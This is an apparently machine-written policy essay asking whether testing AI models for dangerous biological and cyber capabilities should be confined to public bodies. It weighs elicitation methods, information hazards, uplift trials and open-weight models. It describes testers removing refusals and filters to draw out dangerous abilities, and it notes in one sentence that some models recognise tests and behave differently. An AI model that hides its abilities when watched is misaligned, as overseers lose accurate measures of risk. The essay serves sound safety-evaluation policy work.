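# Should the Testing of AI for Dangerous Capabilities Be Confined to Public Institutions?

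## What elicitation is and what confining it would mean

Dangerous-capability testing means finding out whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The companies that build the most capable models do much of it themselves, often before release, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. Private testing firms, nonprofits and government institutes do it too. To learn whether a model can do something dangerous, a tester has to try to get the model to do it, or something close to it. The question of confinement is whether companies should be free to try this, or whether only governments and bodies they approve should do it.

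Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task, even one it would normally refuse.

### What a tester does

Testers and subject experts first work out how an attack might unfold, then pick tasks that stand in for its difficult steps, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes what its member companies do. The cheapest tests are question sets that software can mark quickly. The most expensive have people work through a simulation of a long stretch of the scenario, some with the model and some without.

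Testers also have to deal with refusals. Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a test score may not distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that doesn't know the answer. A model trained never to give tax advice, for example, would score zero on a tax exam however much tax law it knew. To get around this, testers use a safeguard-reduced model, which is a version with some refusals or misuse filters removed. The Frontier Model Forum calls these "low-refusal models" and argues for keeping them because attackers with fairly modest resources can get past an ordinary model's refusals, so a test that stops at the refusals underestimates what those attackers could obtain.

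Testers can also give the model tools and more computing time. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the general techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, several answers from which the tester picks the best, and a scaffold, which is software that guides the model through repeated drafts and decisions. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. It also calls the work "part science, part craft". Companies use the same techniques to make their models write better software, so a rule that defined elicitation by technique would also cover ordinary product development. The rule would instead have to define elicitation by the subject of the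 test or the state of the model.

Sometimes the tester also trains the model further on material from the subject being tested. This matters most when a company plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who downloads them can train the model in the same way.

The more ambitious tests end by comparing people who use the model with people who work without it. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other available resources. The Frontier Model Forum describes uplift studies as controlled trials in which the alternative might be an internet search. A harmless version would split 200 people who have never repaired a bicycle into two equal groups, and give one group a web browser and the other a browser and a model. If 55 people in the first group and 70 in the second fix the gears, the uplift is 15 percentage points, whatever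 the model scores on a written exam about bicycles. Governments seldom ask for this kind of evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists 136 provisions on AI, and human uplift testing appears in two places: the EU's code of practice and AISI's 2024 approach to evaluations.

### Why a failed test proves little

A tester who sees a model complete a task knows that it can, but a failure shows only that the model failed under those conditions, as Barnett and Thiergart argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). In their example, now an old one, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in a benchmark. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% of those flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

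The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more skilled or better funded effort could. AISI researchers have measured something like it on harmless material. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more computing time than testers usually allow. They counted it in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

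| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

These averages hide wide differences between models, and the mathematics sample had only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was about 15 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right and about 8 when it did not. Still, a tester who stopped at the usual budget would have underestimated the models on two of the three benchmarks, and could not have told from the scores which two. On a separate set of 71 computer-security puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million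 tokens. The researchers also warn that the underestimate may grow, because newer models tend to make better use of large budgets.

The gap determines how reassuring a low score is. Suppose experts would start to worry about a model that scored 60 on some test, and a new model scores 45. That score is reassuring only if nobody could raise it by 15 points by trying harder. An outsider cannot judge this without knowing how hard the tester tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is a claim about only one test configuration. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the published reports on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and finds that none gives full details of the elicitation.

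The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers try hard enough to match what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources, plus a margin, because outsiders keep finding better techniques after a release. Barnett and Thiergart set a stricter condition, that testers must be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a hostile state. Testers can have the advantage of access to models without safety training, but only as long as nobody steals those models. On either standard, a test that finds no dangerous ability can still be some evidence that attackers would not find one either, provided the testers made a serious effort and the attackers they had in mind were limited.

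*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came out of a meeting of more than a hundred participants from companies, universities and governments, describes the science of testing for dangerous capabilities as "nascent" and current tests as insufficient to rule out a given harmful ability. By mid-2026, testing had become harder because some models could recognise a test and behave differently in it.

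### What a rule could reach

"Testing" covers several activities, and a rule could confine some of them but not others. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes developing a test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Custody of the results belongs on the list too, since the results may themselves be dangerous.

Designing a test means deciding which ability matters, writing the tasks and working out how to elicit it. Much of this requires neither secrets nor a dangerous model. But the line between designing a test and running it can be blurry, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025). Someone who elicits by hand has to try things out on a particular model, and may need as much access to it as the person who runs the finished test. A law that let companies design tests but allowed only public bodies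 to run them would have to specify whether that trial and error counts as designing or running.

Holding the results raises a different problem. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Bostrom (2011) set out a typology of such risks in *Information Hazards*. The essay *What are information hazards* repeats one of his mildest types, the spoiler, such as telling a friend how a film ends. The file from a dangerous-capability test could do more harm, because it may show which model helps with which step of an attack and how the tester got it to help. *The Singapore Consensus* treats these two kinds of content differently. A company or country may well want to warn others that a new system poses a global risk, but methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities "could be sensitive to share". Withholding those methods conflicts with outsiders' need to know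 how hard the tester tried, so any rule on testing has to specify who gets to see them.

Interpretation turns a score into a judgement about risk, and often into a decision about release. Someone other than the tester can do it. Stein and colleagues studied nine regimes for checking high-risk industries and found that they divide the work between public and private bodies very differently. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Public involvement was higher where information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could be harmed. The study did not measure which regimes work well.

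Three groups might do this work. Developers, the companies that train the models, have the expertise and the access, but also a commercial interest in a favourable result. Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are private firms and nonprofits separate from the developer. They still depend on developers because, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, developers decide who receives access to a model and in what form. Public evaluators are government bodies, such as AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

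### Four candidate rules

Most existing provisions leave the work to the first of these groups. Of the 136 provisions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow an independent third party. Some do both, where an instrument offers a choice. Confinement, a rule that only public bodies may carry out a given kind of elicitation, would be a sharp change. Under licensing, only approved bodies may carry it out, whether public or private. The main options are as follows.

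| Rule | Developers | Outside evaluators | Public evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public monopoly | Hand models over; may not elicit dangerous capabilities | May not elicit them | Do all such elicitation |
| Licence open to companies | May elicit with a licence | May elicit with a licence | May test alongside licensed bodies |
| Public monopoly for the most hazardous work | May elicit outside the reserved area | May elicit outside the reserved area | Work alone inside the reserved area |
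| Duty to test, with a public check | Must test their own models | May test for a developer or a public body | Check the companies' work and may run tests of their own |

Under a full public monopoly, a company could still measure how well its model writes or codes, but it would learn about the model's dangerous abilities from the government. The public evaluator would need access to the model early enough for the results to matter, and enough staff to produce them. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US would need hundreds of public employees. They recommend sharing the work with private auditors, so a monopoly would presumably need more.

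Licensing would select testers by their fitness for the job rather than by who owns them. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a scheme of this sort for the EU, in which a body would vet and approve outside evaluators and review them periodically. A licence is stronger than the accreditation that Thurnherr and colleagues discuss, which officially endorses good testers without reducing the number of other testers. The harder design choice is whether a developer can hold a licence to test its own models, and on what terms.

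A monopoly on only the most hazardous work would need a boundary, which could be drawn in several places. Thurnherr and colleagues work through examples of who should develop a test. They favour public bodies working in-house on a test of whether a model could give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, when it involves deep access to the model and possibly classified information. For an uplift study that uses only unclassified biology, they would have governments fund outside evaluators and perhaps oblige companies to develop tests as well. They recommend the same for cyber misuse when the tester works only from the model's inputs and outputs. In these examples, the choice of developer depends more on secrecy and depth of access than on the subject. Stein and colleagues draw a similar line for running the tests, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds, in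 summarising their view, that the public auditors should hold security clearances. These are all recommendations about who should do the work, whereas a monopoly would also ban anyone else from doing it.

A duty to test requires companies to run tests that a full public monopoly would forbid. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach. According to *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Article 55 covers evaluations by the companies that provide models, and Article 92 covers evaluations by the EU's AI Office and outside evaluators. The public check exists partly because of the elicitation gap. In the terms of *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a company's own result is a lower bound on what its model can do, so the duty cannot rest on the company alone. The same paper recommends that companies publish their results as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions. Companies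 that plan to release a model's weights would have to do the elicitation first, because they cannot control what others elicit from the model after release.

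## The arguments for confinement and the replies

Nobody appears to have defended a full public monopoly in print. The closest proposals, from Stein et al. and Thurnherr et al., would give public bodies only the most sensitive work. Thurnherr et al. start from four ways of developing a test.

| Who develops the test | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A public body | Information security, independence, access to classified material | Expensive; does nothing to build up other testers |
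| A public body with contractors | Specialist skill, easier oversight, access to classified material | Expensive; takes coordination |
| A third party with a grant from a public body or a company | More testers, replication, room to experiment | Less quality control, less public accountability |
| The AI company | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

Thurnherr and colleagues use nine criteria to choose among these. They first ask who could develop the test, which depends on skills, clearances, money and access to the model. Among those who could, they look for a developer who is quick and independent enough for the risk in question. The answer differs from test to test, so their method doesn't lead to a monopoly. They also see a reason to avoid one, since public budgets can fall and a country that relied on one public evaluator would have a "single point of failure".

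The case for confinement therefore has to borrow from people who wanted something milder.

### What testing leaves behind

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists what an attacker could use from a test: its results, methods and question sets, and any models that testers train along the way. Results can show that a new weapon is feasible, which may be enough to start a rival programme. A technique that works on one model may work on similar ones, and other people can train their own models on the question sets. The paper distinguishes between training models by routine use of existing methods and training them in ways original enough to count as research. It compares such research to gain-of-function work in virology and suggests that it may need very high security.

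This hazard supports confinement only if testers are also producing something that attackers could not easily produce themselves, and public bodies are better at guarding it. The second condition is far from obvious. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* accepts that evaluators' work might lead to systems more dangerous than the ones they started with. The precautions it describes include regular attempts to break into the institute's own systems, code names for companies and test exercises, and small groups of staff who see only what they need. A company could adopt all of these. The hazard is a good reason for a security standard, but it favours confining testing to public bodies only if they meet the standard and companies can't or won't.

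Both premises can be tested. Researchers could give two equally skilled teams the same model and a harmless task that it does badly, and let only one team see an earlier tester's files. The difference in how quickly the teams succeed would indicate how much a leak helps. Finding out who guards the files better would require comparable records of breaches at public and private testers.

### Who profits from the verdict

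A company that tests its own model decides how hard to look for dangerous capabilities and how to interpret the score, and a reassuring score lets it release the model sooner. Thurnherr and colleagues see a conflict of interest in developing, running and interpreting a test, especially when a regulator will rely on the result. They think the importance of the conflict depends on the size of the risk and on whether an outsider can check the work. Outside evaluators have a weaker version of the same problem if they need repeat business from the companies they test.

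According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by companies or by vendors the companies pick. The biosecurity group SecureBio adds in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that companies often set the scope of outside tests and are not required to act on the findings. Both groups want stronger independent testing, the first through accreditation and the second through guaranteed access, but neither proposal would make companies stop testing.

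There is less evidence that the conflict of interest has distorted test results. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines the biological tests described in companies' published reports. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. That could reflect a preference for easy tests, but question sets are also cheap and allow comparison between models. Companies do publish unwelcome results. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biological knowledge. But a warning about a powerful model is also decent publicity, so these disclosures don't settle whether the companies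 tested their models hard enough.

Having a public evaluator repeat some of a company's tests on the same model would address most of the concern about weak company testing, because a company that made a feeble effort would risk exposure. This requires public staff and access to the models, but not a ban on company testing. Retests would also provide the missing evidence on whether companies overlook dangerous abilities. If retests kept finding such abilities, mostly in models about to go on sale, that would be a strong argument for confining testing to public institutions. But if public testers overlooked the same abilities, moving the work would not help. That is a real possibility, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating the worst case.

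The argument from public authority is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if every company tested honestly, and measurements will not settle it. Stein and colleagues think governments should intervene because AI companies can impose severe harms on people who never agreed to bear them. On this view, a company has no right to decide how much risk of an epidemic other people should live with.

However, it applies mainly to the decision to release a model, which a regulator can make using tests that others ran. Stein and colleagues also found that arrangements change as a field matures. In fields such as aviation and the life sciences, public bodies learned from continued access to company information, wrote more standardized guidelines and gradually let private auditors take over work the public bodies had done themselves. Reserving some testing for public bodies might therefore suit a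 young field but become unnecessary later. Evidence can at least show whether public bodies use their authority, for instance how often a bad result led one to delay or change a release.

### Secrets on both sides

Governments know things about weapons and attackers that companies do not. Thurnherr and colleagues say that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material. UK AISI says that a detailed account of how an attack might unfold often requires sensitive information about the people who might attempt it. A company without that information could test the wrong step of an attack.

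But Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against overestimating how much of the work needs a clearance. Much biological testing checks whether a model can explain a method or help someone troubleshoot, and an expert can write such tests from open knowledge. Where secrets do matter, a government can bring in cleared contractors or run its own classified test after the company has finished, without banning private testing. A government could find out what the secrets add by running classified and unclassified tests on the same models, and publish only how often the two disagreed.

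Closeness to the security services also carries a risk, because states attack computer systems as well as defend them. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes how states have long found or bought software flaws unknown to the software's makers. In China, newly discovered flaws go to the state, which either reports them or keeps them for offensive operations. If a public tester learned how to draw attack skills out of a model, other parts of its government might want that knowledge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. The appointment is not evidence of misuse, and someone with that background presumably brings the knowledge of threats that supporters of public testing value.

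Governments can also keep results from the public. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), the senator cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and urged the government to allow publication where possible. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The same wire story, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), says the centre's staff report informally to a White House office. At present, companies and outside evaluators can still publish when a government tester does not, but under a government monopoly nobody could.

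Supporters of confinement can fairly answer that some results should stay secret, and that a law could still require a public tester to report flaws to software makers and results to a legislature. Legislators could judge whether such a duty works by checking how many flaws the tester found, how many it reported and how long it took.

### Safeguards and waiting

A developer cannot design a safeguard against an ability it doesn't know its model has, and it has to test again after each change to see whether the safeguard works. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* recommends testing throughout development, so that a developer can alter the training or settle for a smaller model, and again before staff use the model internally. Under a full public monopoly, the developer would have to hand the model over each time and wait.

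AISI's *Early lessons* allows a few days for the lightest, automated tests, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Tests with full expert involvement can take several weeks. A developer that revised its safeguards six times and sent each version for the lightest test would wait six to twelve weeks in total. These figures come from early plans, and automation may since have shortened the tests.

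A government could reduce the delay by placing its testers inside the company. But it would still have to describe their findings in enough detail for the company to fix the problems, which would give the company much of the sensitive information that confinement was supposed to keep from it. Useful evidence would include a record of which safeguards came out of in-house testing and whether developers could have built them from an outsider's summary.

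American export law already restricts who may do some of this testing. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that sharing controlled biological information with a foreign colleague counts as an export, even if both people are in the same San Francisco office. A permit can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing in weeks. A company can delay its release, exclude foreign experts or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bloomfield and colleagues base their argument on the rules and timetables, and do not count the tests that companies dropped. They also see a benefit in the law, which gives companies a reason to test a model before making it public because they might be liable if it gave controlled information to foreigners. Agencies can already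 grant permits that last several years, so companies need not face a new delay each time they test.

Staffing may be harder to arrange. Stein and colleagues assume that a demanding test could occupy up to a dozen people for a single threat. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. Representative Obernolte, whose bill would provide $20 million a year, told FedScoop's audience that the need was closer to $100 million.

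The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre that would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. All these sums are based on companies continuing to test as well. Yet the existing centre's frontier assessment team was not hiring in September 2026, according to NIST (2026).

Governments can choose to give public evaluators larger budgets. Stein and colleagues suggest combining public money with industry fees. Since November 2023, AISI has built what it calls one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. A government that wanted a monopoly on testing could first show that its evaluator tests nearly every major model before release, and thoroughly enough to find what the companies find.

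### The attack on HAWK

People make software safer by looking for ways to attack it, as a case from July 2026 shows. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

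The attack cut HAWK's effective key strength in half. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but restoring the intended security would have meant doubling the key size, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it in late July. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) reports that the designers withdrew the scheme and takes the episode as a sign that the review process works.

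A rule that let only public bodies elicit attack skills from AI models would have forbidden this work unless it made an exception, and the flaw might then have ended up in a standard. The public review was open to everyone, but no one had found the flaw, so it mattered that a private team with a stronger model could look for it.

HAWK was an easy case, however, because nobody was using it and the contest existed to attract attacks. A confinement rule would lose little by exempting work that a system's owner has invited. Anthropic itself asks what researchers should do if a model finds a flaw in a system with immediate real-world consequences. In that case, the danger lies in the time between discovery and repair. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 the freely downloadable model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each,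 before users had received the update. The essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* expects AI flaw-finding to favour defenders eventually, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which fixes reach users slowly.

We should therefore measure how often makers repair a flaw before attackers use it, and whether more testers make this more likely. Checking results also takes time. In the same project, Claude took about a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. A long queue could form if only a few public sites did the testing. None of this carries over easily to biology, because nobody can withdraw a pathogen the way HAWK's designers withdrew a signature scheme.

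### Models that anyone can download

A confinement rule can do little to restrict the testing of open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them in private. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares these models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. On 70 short computer-security tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on a network, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Safeguards hardly interfered with the testing. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a separate evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of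 the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

Epoch AI's estimates are similar. In May it put the lag in its general capability index at four months, and in October it put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months. Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, draws the strong conclusion that it is no longer possible to keep powerful cyber abilities in benign hands.

That conclusion goes a little too far when applied to confinement. If a closed model comes out in January and the lag is four to seven months, a comparable open one arrives between May and August. Until then, the developer controls who can elicit dangerous capabilities from the model, and a rule could apply to the developer. AISI treats those months as time for defenders to prepare, but they can prepare only if somebody has measured what is coming. The files from a test may stay dangerous after the rule stops having any effect,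 because a technique developed on the closed model may also work on the open one. Guarding the files is therefore more important than limiting the number of testers.

The lag between closed and open models could be quite different in biology, and AISI cautions against extending its cyber results to other abilities. A public monopoly on eliciting biological capabilities would protect more if open models lag far behind. If they are already close, a ban on testing elsewhere would mostly restrict law-abiding testers.

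### How many sites are too many

The remaining argument for confinement is that fewer testing sites should mean fewer leaks and accidents. Any site that elicits dangerous capabilities could have one, and in 2026 some cyber tests did reach real systems. Whether the added safety justifies confinement depends on how many dangerous models would go undetected because fewer people were testing them.

As an example with invented figures, suppose fifteen testing sites each have an independent 2% chance of an accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98<sup>15</sup>, or 26%. If confinement reduces the number of sites to two, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup>, or 4%, a reduction of about 22 percentage points. If releasing a dangerous model without recognising the danger does ten times as much harm as an accident, confinement stops being beneficial once it raises the yearly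 chance of such a release by 22 ÷ 10, or about 2.2 points. If the release does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold is about 0.22 points.

The sites may not be independent, since they may use the same software or contractors, and one flaw could expose several of them. In the extreme case, all fifteen fail together or none does, and the chance of a bad year is 2% whether there are fifteen sites or two. Closing thirteen of them then gains nothing if they would all leak the same file. If each failure does separate damage, the average number of failures is a better measure. It falls from 0.30 to 0.04 a year however closely the sites are linked, and the break-even point becomes 2.6 points.

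The constant 2% risk at each site is harder to defend. Two sites doing the work of fifteen would each do seven and a half times as much, with more staff, models and files, but they might also have much better security. The next table keeps the other invented figures and changes only the risk at each public site.

| Yearly risk at each of the two sites | Chance of at least one accident | Break-even rise in unrecognised dangerous releases |
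|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (much better security) | 1.0% | 2.5 points |
| 2% (unchanged) | 4.0% | 2.2 points |
| 7% (busier) | 13.5% | 1.3 points |
| 14% (risk grows in step with the work) | 26% | 0 |

In the last row, confinement brings no safety, because the accidents have moved with the work. But better security adds little to the break-even point, since even two perfectly safe sites could remove only the original 26 points. The table also does not include the risk that a breach at a site holding every company's files could do more damage than a breach at one company.

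The rise in missed releases is just as uncertain. Missed releases could even fall, because public testers with secret knowledge of threats might catch models that companies would have let through. Confinement would then help on both counts. Paired tests of the same models would help to show whether missed releases would rise or fall, and accident records would need to count accidents per test as well as per site. Closing thirteen sites would still remove fewer than thirteen targets, because the developers among them would keep the models that a thief would want.

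## Biological uplift studies outside government

Companies and nonprofits have run some of the best-documented tests of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology. Most of these tests only measured an ability that a model already had. In a few, the testers first increased the ability to learn how far an attacker could take it. The case for restricting these few is stronger, because they produce a model that could do harm if it got out.

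### Questions for virologists

According to SecureBio, its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many with images, about what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. They cover methods with both good and bad uses, but leave out overtly hazardous material. In the hardest format, a model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. Epoch AI notes that the human comparison group, expert virologists with internet access, averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

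Models passed that average by early 2025. In April 2026, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% by June, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. An unofficial extract from Anthropic's test results, *RSP Evaluations*, gives 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. These scores may not all come from the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full set, but Beam's developer used only the 107 that need no images.

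SecureBio could measure some of this only because OpenAI cooperated. For the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI switched off its filter on biological content for a week. Refusals still spoiled some comparisons with older models. On a related test about the pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a version not trained to refuse. On a task about DNA-order screening, the version meant for launch refused outright, while the unrestricted one got the highest score SecureBio had recorded.

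Confining the virology test to public bodies would have prevented very little harm, because a leaked copy would mostly contain advice on fixing ordinary experiments. The restriction would also have deprived developers of one of the few tests they share. A rule would be better applied to the unrestricted models, since a thief could use one immediately.

### Two days to write a plan

A model that answers experts' questions might still be useless to a beginner, so in 2025 Anthropic ran an uplift trial on Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. According to the system card, the safety report published with the models, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

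The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic expresses uplift as a ratio, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. With groups this small, a few unusually able participants could have shifted the averages, though the gap between 25% and 63% is large.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that figure to rule out the danger. It released the model with stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, and said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Other tests also raised concern, including conversations in which biodefence specialists found substantially increased risk in parts of the process.

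As Epoch AI pointed out, the upper threshold is odd because five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have achieved a ratio above 4. Anthropic also listed an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but it did not publish the rubric outsiders would need to judge either number.

Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results from the public but gives its outside testers the complete assessment. The hazardous material in this trial was mainly the plans and the grading notes, which would show an attacker which ideas experts thought better. A successful uplift trial also leaves some participants with a better plan than they could have written alone. Whoever runs one needs to choose participants carefully and control what they take home, and a public institution won't necessarily do either.

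Confining testing to public institutions would have kept those files out of private hands. But Anthropic would then have had to choose its safeguards without the trial, unless a government ran it in time for the launch. Other companies were producing little of this evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic, although Meta had run one on an earlier model, Llama 3.

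### Novices at the bench

A written plan does not show that its author could carry it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls text-based trials imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. In 2024 the company ran a small laboratory study in which eight people carried out basic procedures. The study found no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help.

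A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025, funded by the Frontier Model Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked for eight weeks on five harmless tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. They received training only in safety and in how to use AI models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

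The main question was how many would complete the three central tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is fairly good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

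Access to models appeared to help modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did not do noticeably better. About 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, which suggests some of the available help went unused.

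Models helped much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with a model had an accuracy of more than 17%, compared with about 5% for those without one. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which the two groups scored about the same. Hong and colleagues suggest that models help less in the lab than on question sets because novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and because some skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

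The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons. It judged that the model did not cross its next threshold, for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". According to *RSP Evaluations*, average scores in a later virology uplift trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview. Another large laboratory trial, with current models and people who have practised using them, would be more informative than either figure.

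An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing and approved publication. The arrangement was private, and each funder had one representative on the board. Critics could reasonably want a board without a representative from the industry's own forum.

A rule confining tests of safeguard-reduced models to public institutions would have stopped the trial, but a rule covering only hazardous subjects might have allowed it, because the tasks were harmless. A public evaluator could have run it instead, at considerable expense, since 153 people attending 39 four-hour sessions would spend nearly 24,000 hours in the laboratory. Without the trial, the argument about novices would rest mostly on written tests, which make models look more useful than they proved in the laboratory. Supporters of confinement need this evidence too, since their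 case is weaker if models do little for novices.

### What harmless tasks leave unproved

Stand-in tasks like these let testers measure a skill without handling dangerous materials or writing dangerous instructions. If the records leak, readers learn only ordinary laboratory technique. Testers can also publish more of their methods and hire students instead of people with security clearances.

The tasks in these studies differ from the threat itself. In the laboratory trial, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some procedures and judged each task separately. They did not test whether anyone could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project. Success with a harmless virus also does not prove that a model would be as helpful with a dangerous one, about which it may have learned less.

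Epoch AI expected laboratory studies to overstate the danger if the tasks were too simple or the equipment was free. The studies could also understate it, because real attackers might have more time and determination than paid volunteers.

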